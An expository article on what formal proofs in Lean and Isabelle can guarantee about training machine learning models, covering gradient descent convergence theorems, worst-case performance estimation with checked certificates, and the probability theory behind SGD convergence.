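# Formal proof and the training of machine learning models: what theorem provers can guarantee

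## What does it mean to prove something about training?

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all modern models, including large language models, are trained with some version of gradient descent. This procedure can be written in one line of mathematics, so people can prove theorems about it, and over the past decade researchers have begun to write such proofs in a form that a computer can check. But a theorem about the mathematical procedure doesn't automatically apply to the program that implements it, and neither kind of theorem establishes what a particular trained model will do.

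### Gradient descent

The loss is a function f of the parameters that measures the model's error, usually as an average over the training examples. Its gradient, ∇f(x), is the list of slopes of the loss at the current parameters x, one slope for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the other way, again and again:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t)

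The factor η is the step size, which practitioners also call the learning rate.

Suppose a model has one parameter x and the loss f(x) = x²/2, whose gradient is x. Starting from x₀ = 4 with step size η = 0.5, the first step of gradient descent gives 4 − 0.5 · 4 = 2 and the second gives 2 − 0.5 · 2 = 1, so the loss falls from 8 to 2 to 0.5. With η = 3, the same rule moves x from 4 to −8 and then to 16, and the loss rises from 8 to 32 to 128. The claim "gradient descent works" is therefore false without a condition on the step size, and a true version usually needs conditions on the loss as well.

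Computing the exact gradient means going through every training example before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes less computation per step because it estimates the gradient from a random sample of the examples, in the simplest case just one. Real training uses SGD and its relatives. Bach (2022), in *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization*, traces the exact method to Cauchy in 1847 and SGD to Robbins and Monro in 1951.

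### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. People, and now AI systems, use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs. Much of the recent work on training uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older proof assistants.

To prove a new statement in Lean, the user imports known definitions and theorems from a library, writes the statement in Lean's language, and then writes a proof with the help of tactics, small programs that fill in steps (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). The library is usually Mathlib, which in August 2026 held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Without it, anyone proving a claim about gradient descent would first have to construct the real numbers. But Mathlib used to lack the gradient in the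 form that training needs. The update x − η∇f(x) subtracts a multiple of the gradient from a point, so the gradient has to be a vector, whereas Mathlib described the derivative as a linear map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, defined the gradient as a vector, and Mathlib has since adopted that definition from their library, Optlib.

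The soundness of Lean depends on its kernel, a small component that only checks finished proofs. Tactics can be long, clever and full of bugs, but each must output a complete proof in Lean's core language, which the kernel then checks. According to the Lean reference manual, a faulty tactic therefore does not endanger the system's soundness. Checking a proof also takes little time compared with writing one. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) contains a convergence proof for one accelerated gradient method that runs to 7,384 lines of Lean in 22 files, and the kernel accepted it in 155 seconds.

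The kernel itself must also be trusted, and a bug in it came to light in July 2026. The Lean (2026) release notes describe how the bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, let malicious code get a proof of any statement, even a contradiction, past the kernel. The developers fixed it. The usual protection against such bugs is to use independent checkers, because a false proof then has to get past several programs at once. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, more than twenty checkers accepted the whole of Mathlib, which takes the official kernel 33.7 minutes to check.

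Users also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard. Any other is an assumption that somebody added, a calculation that Lean ran outside the kernel, or a marker for a gap in the proof, which authors leave with the keyword `sorry`. No kernel can establish that the formal statement is the one its author intended. For example, Zhang and Shum (2026) report in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* that their earlier formulation of smoothness required the bound to hold for every constant L instead of one fixed L, which is true only when the gradient is constant.

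### One formal statement, line by line

Here is the theorem that Li and colleagues proved about gradient descent with a fixed step size, with a gloss for each piece.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem gradient_method_fix_stepsize` | The name by which later proofs can cite the result. |
| `{alg : GD_fixed_stepsize f f' x₀}` | `alg` is any run of gradient descent on the loss `f` from the starting point `x₀`. The definition behind this line contains the update rule. It also requires that `f'` really is the gradient of `f`, that the step size is positive, and that the loss is L-smooth: the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. |
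| `(hfun : ConvexOn ℝ Set.univ f)` | Assumption: the loss is convex, so a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph. |
| `(step₂ : alg.a ≤ 1 / alg.l)` | Assumption: the step size is at most 1/L. |
| `: ∀ k : ℕ,` | The conclusion starts here and holds for every whole number k from 0 upwards. |
| `f (alg.x (k + 1)) - f xm` | The loss after k + 1 steps, minus the loss at a comparison point `xm`, ... |
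| `≤ 1 / (2 * (k + 1) * alg.a) * ‖x₀ - xm‖ ^ 2` | ... is at most the squared distance from the start to `xm`, divided by 2(k + 1) times the step size. |

The toy loss x²/2 is convex and L-smooth with L = 1, so the theorem covers the run with step size 0.5. For two steps and the comparison point 0, it bounds the excess loss by 16/(2 · 2 · 0.5) = 8. The actual excess loss was 0.5. The bound is very loose because it has to hold for every smooth convex loss. Specialists call a bound like this one, which shrinks as the number of steps grows, a convergence rate. The theorem does not apply to the run with step size 3, which violates `step₂`.

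Textbooks take `xm` to be the point that minimizes the loss. While writing the formal proof, Li and colleagues noticed that it never uses this fact, so the inequality holds for any point. Formalization can also reveal assumptions that textbooks leave unstated. *AI4SLT*, a Lean development of statistical learning theory, exposed such assumptions, along with missing details, in standard textbooks on the subject.

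### Provers and bounding methods

The Lean tutorial distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using it to verify an existing one. Proof assistants concentrate on verifying proofs, while automated provers search for them. A satisfiability solver or an SMT solver (which combines logical search with special procedures for arithmetic and other domains) takes a formula and looks for a proof or a counterexample without human guidance. Such programs suit closed questions, such as whether any input in a given range makes a small network change its answer. They are much less suited to the theorem in the table, whose proof has to handle every convex loss and any number of steps. According to the tutorial, automated systems also often give up guaranteed soundness for speed. A sound method never declares a false property true, though it may fail to confirm a true one. The two kinds of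 tool overlap in practice, because a Lean tactic can call an automated prover and have the kernel check the result.

Sound bounding methods are more modest than either, since they calculate limits that a quantity cannot exceed rather than prove a general theorem. The basic tool is the interval enclosure, a pair of numbers between which the unknown quantity is certain to lie. A program computes with enclosures by replacing each arithmetic operation with one that returns an interval containing every result the operation could give.

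Suppose we know only that x in the toy example lies between 3 and 5. A step with η = 0.5 halves x, so the result must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. Plain interval arithmetic computes x − 0.5x as [3, 5] − [1.5, 2.5] = [0.5, 3.5], because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. This interval is sound but three times as wide as necessary, and the excess width can build up over many steps.

### Five things a guarantee can be about

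TorchLean is a Lean library for building and verifying neural networks. Its documentation, in *Optimization Theory*, distinguishes the update a program executes, the ideal update it approximates, and the theorem about the ideal update, so that people don't mistake a falling loss curve for a proof of convergence. Bach distinguishes guarantees for a training algorithm from guarantees for the predictor it produces. If we combine these distinctions and treat randomness and the individual run separately, we get five objects.

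A theorem about the idealised algorithm has the form shown in the table: for every loss with certain properties and every step size in a certain range, the sequence of parameters behaves in a certain way. Such theorems have also been proved outside Lean. *First-Order Methods for Smooth Convex Optimization in Isabelle/HOL* (Lyu, 2026) presents a library of them built around projected gradient descent, a variant for parameters that must stay inside a permitted set. These theorems assume exact real numbers and exact gradients, so they do not cover rounding or sampling. They also assume that the loss has the required properties, such as convexity, which generally does not hold for neural networks. According to Bach, general guarantees of reaching the global optimum are impossible to obtain for non-convex problems.

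When the gradients are random, the guarantee is probabilistic. It may bound the average loss over all the random draws, or state that training converges with probability one. It requires an assumption about the noise, typically that the estimated gradient is correct on average. Even when the average loss is bounded, an individual run can do far worse. So far, most of these guarantees have been checked only by peer review. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system of AI agents that translates published convergence proofs into Lean, is an attempt to have them checked by machine as well.

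For software, the theorem is that a program meets its specification, the precise description of what it should compute. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean and proved that the gradients it samples equal the true gradients on average. They wanted a proof because a bug in the gradient code may go unnoticed for years. Such a bug often just makes a model learn badly, which noisy data or a poor choice of model can also do. Attempting a proof can expose the bug. In their teaching example, a programmer wants the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). The proof gets stuck on the false goal 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right-hand side is the correct answer. Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers, while the running program used floating-point arithmetic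 and an outside library for its matrix operations. Correct gradients also don't guarantee that training will succeed.

A guarantee about one run fixes the data, the starting point and the number of steps. It might confine the final parameters to a box, or bound the reachable set, which is all the parameter values that training could have produced if someone had altered a few of the examples. Most of these guarantees come from bounding methods. Each holds only for that run, so a new dataset requires a new calculation.

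The last object is the trained model, whose parameters are fixed numbers. How they were reached no longer matters. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* mentions a typical question, which is whether a classifier keeps its prediction across a whole region of inputs. A positive answer applies to every point in that region but to none outside it. It also does not show whether another round of training would produce a model with the same property.

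Guarantees of different kinds do not automatically combine into one. The TorchLean documentation outlines a possible way to combine three theorems, one about the gradient code, one bounding the rounding error and one about the ideal update, but describes this as future work.

### What practitioners hope for

Proofs are useful because a theorem covers every case that its assumptions allow, whereas tests only sample cases. Tests can still give statistical guarantees. By a standard inequality that Bach cites, if the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 and is measured on 10,000 fresh examples, the true average loss exceeds the measured average by no more than about 0.02, with 99 per cent confidence. But this holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples, and the average loss can be low even if the model fails badly on a rare input.

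In January 2026 a pseudonymous researcher opened a thread on the Lean community's chat server to recruit collaborators for a library of machine-checked learning theory. GasStationManager (2026), in *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, had already formalized the convergence of SGD with AI help, without having heard of the main theorem the proof relies on. GasStationManager wanted the library to cover why trained models do well on new data, reinforcement learning, and how SGD favours some solutions over others. The larger hope was to verify properties of a neural network system from end to end. GasStationManager called this especially important to AI safety but conceded that nobody knows how to do it at scale.

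Eric Vergo answered with an example, a small network written and trained entirely in Lean that recognizes handwritten digits with about 93 per cent accuracy. Its three theorems about gradients depend on seven added axioms. They concern an abstract version of the network over the real numbers, because Lean had no adequate theory of the floating-point numbers that the program uses. Vergo wanted to treat the whole training process, including data loading, as the machine under study, but was "not sure if it has any value". GasStationManager thought that a theory that takes the optimizer into account might solve the problem of floating-point rounding, since SGD tolerates noise well and large models now train successfully in low precision, but did not have such a theory.

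By April the library had grown, and *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) lists the convergence of SGD, the theorem that neural networks can approximate a broad class of functions, a result on which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, and a theory of scoring rules for forecasts. All four concern idealised mathematical objects, and none is the end-to-end theorem about a working system.

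## What can be proved about gradient descent on a smooth loss?

Gradient descent measures the slope of the loss at one point and then moves to another, so any guarantee has to assume a limit on how much the slope can change along the way. The usual assumption is L-smoothness. It gives a bound on the loss after a single step, and adding up these bounds over many steps gives the standard convergence theorems. Proof assistants now contain versions of these theorems that differ a good deal in strength.

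### A single step

In symbols, L-smoothness means that, for any two settings x and y of the parameters,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

On a straight walk from x to y, the gradient drifts away from ∇f(x) by at most L times the distance covered so far. The average drift over the walk is therefore at most half of L‖y − x‖, which puts a parabola above the loss:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

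The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Now let y be the point to which gradient descent moves, x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t). The middle term becomes −η‖∇f(x_t)‖² and the last becomes (Lη²/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖², so

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².

The descent inequality guarantees that a step with any step size η between 0 and 2/L lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2L). The proof does not require the loss to be convex.

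No proof can raise the limit of 2/L for a constant step size, because gradient descent can fail to converge at that limit. On the loss f(x) = Lx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL. At η = 2/L that factor is −1, so a nonzero x alternates forever between two points, and with a larger step size it moves farther from the minimum at every step.

Li and colleagues proved the parabola bound in Lean by treating the loss along the line from x to y as a function of one variable and applying a form of the mean value theorem. In the Isabelle library for projected gradient descent, which the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Main_Results* summarizes, the derivation from L-smoothness uses that theorem more crudely and gives a parabola with 2L in place of L. The theorem supplies the gradient at an unknown point between x and y, so the proof has to allow for the largest possible change in the gradient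 along the line instead of the average change. This derivation therefore guarantees descent only up to η = 1/L, half the true limit.

### A whole run

Suppose first that the loss is not convex but never falls below some value f_low. The decreases along the run then cannot add up to more than f(x₀) − f_low. Summing the descent inequality over T steps of size 1/L gives

smallest ‖∇f(x_t)‖² among the first T points ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f_low)/T.

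So a long enough run passes through a point with a small gradient, although halving the guaranteed bound on the gradient's size takes four times as many steps. The theorem doesn't identify that point or guarantee that the loss there is low. The gradient also vanishes on plateaus, at saddle points and at poor local minima, so a small gradient doesn't show that the model is good. A run that starts exactly at a local maximum satisfies the theorem without ever moving.

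The Isabelle library contains a small-gradient theorem of this kind, with the summation as a separate lemma that proofs about other methods can reuse. Zhang and Shum formalized a related result in Lean, the Zoutendijk theorem, which applies to line search methods. These methods choose a new step size at each iteration by testing how far the loss falls in the chosen direction.

One way to prove more without convexity is to assume that the gradient is small only where the loss is nearly minimal. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires that ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f⋆) at every x, where f⋆ is the minimum of the loss and μ is a positive constant. With η = 1/L, the descent inequality then implies that each step multiplies the excess loss f(x_t) − f⋆ by at most 1 − μ/L. According to the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, a collection of short proofs, the condition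 is rather strong because it implies that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

If the loss is convex, the descent inequality also controls the distance to a minimizer x⋆. Convexity gives f(x_t) − f⋆ ≤ ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x⋆⟩. Combining this with the descent inequality for η ≤ 1/L and completing the square leads to

f(x_{t+1}) − f⋆ ≤ (‖x_t − x⋆‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x⋆‖²)/(2η).

When we add these inequalities over T steps, the distances cancel in pairs and only the first and last remain. The loss never rises along the run, so the final excess loss is at most the average, and

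f(x_T) − f⋆ ≤ ‖x₀ − x⋆‖²/(2ηT).

This is the rate of order 1/T in the Lean theorem from the previous section's table. Calculating a numerical bound from it requires L and the distance from the starting point to a minimizer, both of which are usually unknown in practice. The theorem also does not guarantee that the parameters get close to a minimizer. Kim (2024) notes in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent* that for convex losses, the best general bound on this distance is that it does not increase. For example, on the loss μx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − ημ, so for any fixed number of steps, a small enough μ leaves x almost unchanged. The 1/T bound still holds because the loss is tiny from the start.

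Strong convexity excludes such flat losses. A loss is μ-strongly convex if

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²

for all x and y, so that a parabola also lies below the loss. There is then exactly one minimizer, and gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies the squared distance to it by at most a fixed factor q < 1 at every step. After T steps the squared distance is at most q^T times what it was. Specialists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the distance falls along a straight line. It is a strong guarantee about finding the minimizer of the training loss, and it carries no information about how the model at that minimizer does on new data.

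### One quadratic, four lemmas

The loss f = ½(x₁² + 10x₂²) has gradient (x₁, 10x₂), so μ = 1, L = 10 and the limit on the step size is 0.2. A step of size η multiplies x₁ by 1 − η and x₂ by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.19 the factors are 0.81 and −0.9, so both coordinates shrink. With η = 0.21 they are 0.79 and −1.1. The first coordinate shrinks slightly faster, but the second changes sign and grows in magnitude by a tenth at every step. After 50 steps it is about 117 times its starting size.

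With η = 0.1, the second coordinate becomes zero after one step, and each step multiplies the first by 0.9, so its squared distance from the minimum is multiplied by 0.81. Depending on the lemma, a user may be able to prove only a slower rate.

In TorchLean's *Gradient Descent*, the Lean theorem `step_norm_sq_le` gives the factor q = 1 − 2ημ + η²L². The theorem concerns any map g, not necessarily a gradient, under two assumptions. Strong monotonicity requires ⟨x − y, g(x) − g(y)⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖², and the Lipschitz condition requires ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. After a step from x and a step from y, the squared distance between the two points is

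‖x − y‖² − 2η⟨x − y, g(x) − g(y)⟩ + η²‖g(x) − g(y)‖²,

and inserting the assumptions yields q. On the quadratic, q is below 1 only for step sizes under 0.02. Its lowest value, reached at η = 0.01, is 0.99, which means 1,375 steps to reduce the squared distance a millionfold. The exact factor of 0.81 at η = 0.1 needs 66.

The bound at η = 0.01 is about twice as large as necessary, since the true factor there is 0.9801 and 688 steps are enough. The remaining tenfold difference arises because the lemma only covers very small step sizes. For the maps it covers, q is the best possible factor, because a map that combines a weak pull towards the minimizer with a strong rotation around it attains q exactly. The gradient of a loss cannot rotate in this way, and a proof that uses this fact can give a much better bound.

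Li and colleagues did use it. Their Lean library contains the inequality

⟨∇f(x) − ∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ (μL/(μ + L))‖x − y‖² + (1/(μ + L))‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²

for losses that are both smooth and strongly convex, and derives from it a factor of 1 − 2ημL/(μ + L) for step sizes up to 2/(μ + L). The Isabelle library takes another route. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Projected_Gradient_Descent_Linear_Rate* combines the one-step distance bound with the parabola below the loss and obtains 1/(1 + ημ). The exact worst-case factor appears in Goujaud, Moucer and colleagues (2022), *PEPit*, which presents a Python package for worst-case analysis. With the numbers of the quadratic and η = 0.1, the four compare as follows.

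| Source | Factor on squared distance | Value | Steps for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | 1 − 2ημ + η²L² | 1.8 | no guarantee |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | 1/(1 + ημ) | 0.909 | 145 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 − 2ημL/(μ + L) | 0.818 | 69 |
| Goujaud and colleagues | max{(1 − ηL)², (1 − ημ)²} | 0.81 | 66 |

All four are correct, and a proof assistant would accept any of them. A user who checks only that a convergence theorem exists could end up with a guarantee twenty times weaker than another of the four.

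### What the Lean libraries cover

Besides plain gradient descent, the library that Li and colleagues published in 2024 covers the subgradient method, which handles losses with kinks but converges only at a rate of order 1/√T. It also includes the proximal gradient method, which handles a smooth loss plus a second convex term that may have kinks, such as a penalty on large parameters, and reaches order 1/T. Nesterov's accelerated method improves this to 1/T² by carrying momentum from earlier steps. The convergence theorems for gradient descent hold in any Hilbert space, so they do not depend on the number of parameters. Zhang and Shum report that the group at Peking University has since added conditions for recognizing an optimum under constraints and methods that update the parameters in blocks.

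The convergence theory in George, Cruden and colleagues' *TorchLean* (2026) is newer and smaller. Its theorems concern a general map g so that users can later apply them to the gradients of concrete models. A second theorem iterates the one-step theorem to show that the squared distance to a reference point shrinks geometrically if q lies between 0 and 1.

To apply either theorem, a user has to show that the loss's gradient meets both assumptions. TorchLean's *Smooth + Strongly Convex ⇒ Strongly Monotone Gradient (Bridge Lemma)* derives strong monotonicity from strong convexity, but leaves the corresponding step for smoothness to later work. Separate theorems in TorchLean's *Runtime Optimizer Equations* cover the update rules that the system executes. One shows that AdamW, a common optimizer, makes the same parameter update as the older Adam when its weight decay, which pulls the parameters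 towards zero, is switched off. These theorems are algebraic facts and do not imply convergence.

### Computing the worst case

It is hard to tell whether a rate proved with hand-made lemmas could still be improved. Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, introduced a systematic approach called performance estimation, which treats finding an algorithm's worst case as an optimization problem. The problem is to find the L-smooth convex loss and the starting point, within a distance R of a minimizer, that together leave the largest excess loss after N steps.

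The unknown in this problem is a whole function, which no solver can handle directly. But gradient descent only ever uses the loss at the points it visits. Drori and Teboulle therefore replaced the function with a finite list: the points x₀, …, x_N and x⋆, with a loss value f_i and a gradient g_i at each. Every L-smooth convex loss satisfies

f_i ≥ f_j + ⟨g_j, x_i − x_j⟩ + ‖g_i − g_j‖²/(2L)

for each pair of points, so they imposed these inequalities on the list. Some lists that pass might not come from any real loss. In that case the computed worst case would be too pessimistic, but it would still be a valid bound.

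Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur proved in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) that any list satisfying the inequalities for all pairs does come from a smooth convex loss. They also found the corresponding conditions for strong convexity. The computed worst case is therefore exact, and the solution yields a loss on which the algorithm performs that badly.

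The problem becomes solvable if we also replace the points and gradients with the matrix G of their inner products. This works because the problem depends on the points and gradients only through those products. G is always positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and the constraints and the objective are linear in its entries. The problem is therefore a semidefinite program, for which good solvers exist. Its size depends on the number of steps and not on the number of parameters, so a single small calculation covers models of every size.

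PEPit automates these conversions. The user writes the algorithm almost as they would to run it, and the package builds the semidefinite program and calls a solver. For one gradient step with L = 1, μ = 0.1 and step size 1, which has the same proportions as the quadratic with η = 0.1, PEPit prints 0.8100000029. In this form, the approach requires step sizes that do not depend on the loss, which excludes Adam because it rescales its steps according to past gradients.

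For convex losses, performance estimation has more than halved the textbook bound. At step size 1/L, the classical bound on the excess loss that Drori and Teboulle quote is LR²/(2N), while the exact worst case is LR²/(4N + 2). They proved the exact rate for step sizes up to 1/L and conjectured it for the rest. Kim proved the conjecture for every constant step size below 2/L, and its extension to strongly convex losses. In the convex case the theorem reads

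f(x_N) − f⋆ ≤ max{1/(1 + 2NηL), (1 − ηL)^{2N}} · LR²/2.

The two entries come from different worst-case losses. One is a parabola that turns into a straight line, on which small steps make slow progress, and the other is a pure parabola, on which large steps overshoot. The best constant step size makes the two entries equal. For a single step it is 1.5/L, which lowers the bound from LR²/6 to LR²/8.

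### From decimals to a proof

The number 0.8100000029 is not yet a proof, because a solver works with rounded arithmetic and stops when it is close enough. The proof comes from the dual of the semidefinite program. Its solution assigns a nonnegative weight, or multiplier, to each inequality, and the weighted inequalities, plus a sum of squares, add up to the desired bound. For the constants of the quadratic and η = 0.1, the certificate fits on one line. Write d for x − y and h for ∇f(x) − ∇f(y). Then

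0.81‖d‖² − ‖d − 0.1h‖² = 0.02⟨h − d, 10d − h⟩ + 0.01‖h − d‖².

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out. The inner product on the right is nonnegative by the inequality that Li and colleagues formalized, and the last term is a square. The left side is therefore nonnegative, which means that a step multiplies the squared distance by at most 0.81. The proof doesn't depend on how the numbers 0.02 and 0.01 were found, so a bug in the solver wouldn't invalidate it.

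A proof that holds for any number of steps needs a formula for the multipliers, which researchers usually guess from the solver's output. Kim explains that this is hard because many different sets of multipliers prove the same bound, so solvers give inconsistent answers with no pattern. Drori and Teboulle forced most of the multipliers to be zero, which left a recognizable formula for step sizes up to 1/L. For larger steps, suitable multipliers of this kind do not always exist. Kim instead fixed the choice of multipliers in a mirror-image problem, which bounds the final gradient rather than the final loss. Kim also supplied MATLAB programs to verify the long algebra.

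*The Grimmer–Shu–Wang Certificate and the Drori–Teboulle Minimax Constant-Stepsize Bound for N≥3* (2026) proves that a simpler pattern of multipliers, which Grimmer, Shu and Wang had conjectured, gives a valid certificate at the best constant step size. *Constant Steps Are s-Composable* (2026) gives another exact certificate for gradient descent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the proof strategy.

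For a fixed number of steps, a program can do the conversion without guessing. *Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) describes one whose results Lean checks. Its main example is two steps of the proximal gradient method. The certificate must satisfy nine exact linear equations in 21 unknowns, which are the bound and twenty multipliers. The program rounds some of the solver's decimals to fractions with a common denominator and solves the equations for the remaining unknowns, so this part of the identity holds exactly. It then computes the leftover matrix and tries to write it as a sum of squares with nonnegative weights, again in exact fractions. If a check fails, it tries the next denominator, up to 64 times.

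Rounding weakens the bound slightly. One certificate proves that the excess loss after two steps is at most 62500/499999 times LR². The best possible constant is 1/8, which is smaller by about one part in 500,000. Guo and Ang ran the solver with eight settings and got seven distinct outputs, and the program turned each into a proof that Lean accepted. Lean took between 46 and 68 seconds to check each proof on a laptop processor.

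A valid certificate needs the right inequalities as well as correct algebra. Guo and Ang demonstrated this with a forgery. They replaced one of the genuine constraints with the assumption that the excess loss is at most zero, which immediately gives a bound of zero. The forgery passed the check of the algebra, but a second check, which compares every constraint with the intended problem, rejected it. Guo and Ang also proved a general theorem in Lean that connects the finite list to real losses. It states that every run of the algorithm on any loss that meets the assumptions produces a list satisfying the constraints. They had to prove this theorem only once, so a new certificate requires computation but no new mathematics.

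For a single step of ordinary gradient descent, rounding also gave a bound slightly above the best possible one, LR²/6. Guo and Ang avoided this by building a separate certificate that gives the known constant 1/6 exactly. They proved in Lean that the bound LR²/6 holds and that no smaller bound is possible. Their worst-case loss, for a start at R, is the parabola Lx²/2 up to x = R/3 and a straight line with slope LR/3 after that. A step of size 1/L moves from R to 2R/3, where the loss is exactly LR²/6. The automatic program handles only the two-step proximal method. They also checked separate certificates for one to three proximal steps and for two steps of gradient descent, but none of these results covers a run of arbitrary length.

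Lean proofs that start from performance estimation can cover any number of steps if someone finds the general formula. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* gives two examples, both for accelerated methods whose step sizes came from a numerical search for the best worst case. Language models proposed the formulas and proofs, and Lean checked the convergence theorems. The first method reduces the squared gradient of a convex loss at a rate of order 1/N⁴ in the number of steps N, with a constant about 1.35 times better than the previous best. The second is for strongly convex losses and guarantees that the excess loss after N steps is at most 4(1 − √(μ/L))²ᴺ times its initial value. For a loss with the same ratio μ/L as the quadratic, this guarantees a millionfold reduction in 20 steps.

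Researchers have also used numerical certificates to help find faster step-size schedules for plain gradient descent, including Grimmer's long steps and Altschuler and Parrilo's silver step sizes. These schedules include occasional steps longer than 2/L. The loss may rise on those steps, but the sequence as a whole still converges faster than it would with any constant step size.

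## What can be proved when the gradients are noisy?

The descent inequality implies that gradient descent with a small enough step size lowers the loss at every step. SGD has no such guarantee, because it follows an estimate of the gradient that can point the wrong way. At a minimum, where the true gradient is zero, any nonzero estimate pushes the parameters away. The guarantees for SGD are therefore probabilistic. Proving them takes a good deal of probability theory, and part of the work of formalizing them has been adding that theory to proof assistants.

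### Noise with a constant step size

Suppose that each gradient estimate for the loss f(x) = x²/2 is the true gradient x plus fresh noise ξ_t with mean 0 and variance 1. A step of size η then gives

x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t − ηξ_t.

Write E for the average over all the random draws. Since the noise is independent of x_t, the mean squared distance from the minimum, v_t = E[x_t²], follows the rule

v_{t+1} = (1 − η)²v_t + η².

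The first term shrinks the starting distance, and the second adds new noise. They balance at η/(2 − η), which is 0.053 for η = 0.1. However long training lasts, x keeps moving around the minimum at a typical distance of 0.23. In a run from x₀ = 4, the contribution of the starting point falls below 0.053 after 28 steps. With η = 0.01, the balance point is about ten times lower, at 0.005, but the starting point's contribution takes 402 steps to fall below it.

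Bounds for SGD usually have the same two parts, a bias term from the starting point and a variance term from the noise. Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the bias term for smooth convex losses and cover every constant step size below 2/L, the whole range in which plain gradient descent is safe. For a μ-strongly convex loss and step sizes up to 1/L, Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that

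E‖x_{t+1} − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)E‖x_t − x⋆‖² + η²σ²,

where σ² is a bound on the variance of the noise. The two terms on the right balance at ησ²/μ. In the example this is 0.1, about twice the true value.

To get all the way to the minimum, SGD needs step sizes that shrink towards zero, but they must not shrink too fast. With η_t = 1/(t + 2)², the factors 1 − η_t multiply to one half over the whole infinite run, so even without noise a run from 4 would only approach 2. With η_t = 1/(t + 1), x_t equals minus the average of the first t noise values, and its variance is 1/t. Its convergence to zero is then the strong law of large numbers, as Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, point out for a general version of this example. The successful schedule satisfies two conditions that go back to Robbins and Monro:

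η₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … = ∞ and η₀² + η₁² + η₂² + … < ∞.

### The record of past samples

The starting point and the sequence of samples determine an entire run. A filtration is the growing record of those samples, and F_t is the record of all samples drawn before step t. Formally, F_t is the collection of events whose occurrence can be decided from those earlier samples. F_t determines the parameters x_t but does not include the sample for step t.

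The conditional expectation E[· | F_t] averages over future samples while holding the record fixed. In the example, E[x_{t+1} | F_t] = (1 − η)x_t, which is a random number because x_t depends on which samples the program drew.

A sequence converges almost surely if the runs on which it fails to converge have total probability zero. Such runs may exist, just as a fair coin could come up heads forever. Convergence on average does not imply almost sure convergence. For example, suppose a quantity equals 1 with probability 1/t at each step t, independently of the other steps, and 0 otherwise. Its average across runs goes to zero, but with probability one it returns to 1 infinitely often and so does not converge.

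### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

In 1971 Robbins and Siegmund published a convergence theorem for quantities that tend to fall on average but may rise at any particular step. Let V_t, A_t, B_t and C_t be nonnegative numbers that the record F_t determines, and suppose that

E[V_{t+1} | F_t] ≤ (1 + A_t)V_t + B_t − C_t.

If the A_t and the B_t each have a finite sum almost surely, then almost surely V_t converges to a finite limit and the C_t have a finite sum. For SGD, V_t is the excess loss, A_t and B_t come from the noise, and C_t is the expected progress.

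Suppose first that A_t and B_t are zero. Then V_t is never negative, and its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value. Such a sequence is called a nonnegative supermartingale, and Doob proved that it almost surely converges to a finite limit.

Weissmann reduces the general case to this one. The proof divides V_t by the product of the factors 1 + A_i so far, which removes the growth that those factors allow. The product stays finite because the A_i have a finite sum. Subtracting the rescaled B terms accumulated so far, and adding the accumulated C terms, gives a sequence that never rises on average. This sequence may become negative, though, and Doob's theorem requires a lower bound. Weissmann therefore freezes the sequence before the accumulated B terms pass a threshold, applies the theorem to the frozen version, and lets the threshold grow. Because the B terms have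 a finite sum, almost every run stays below some threshold and never freezes, so the combined sequence has a finite limit. Since V_t cannot be negative, the C terms also have a finite sum.

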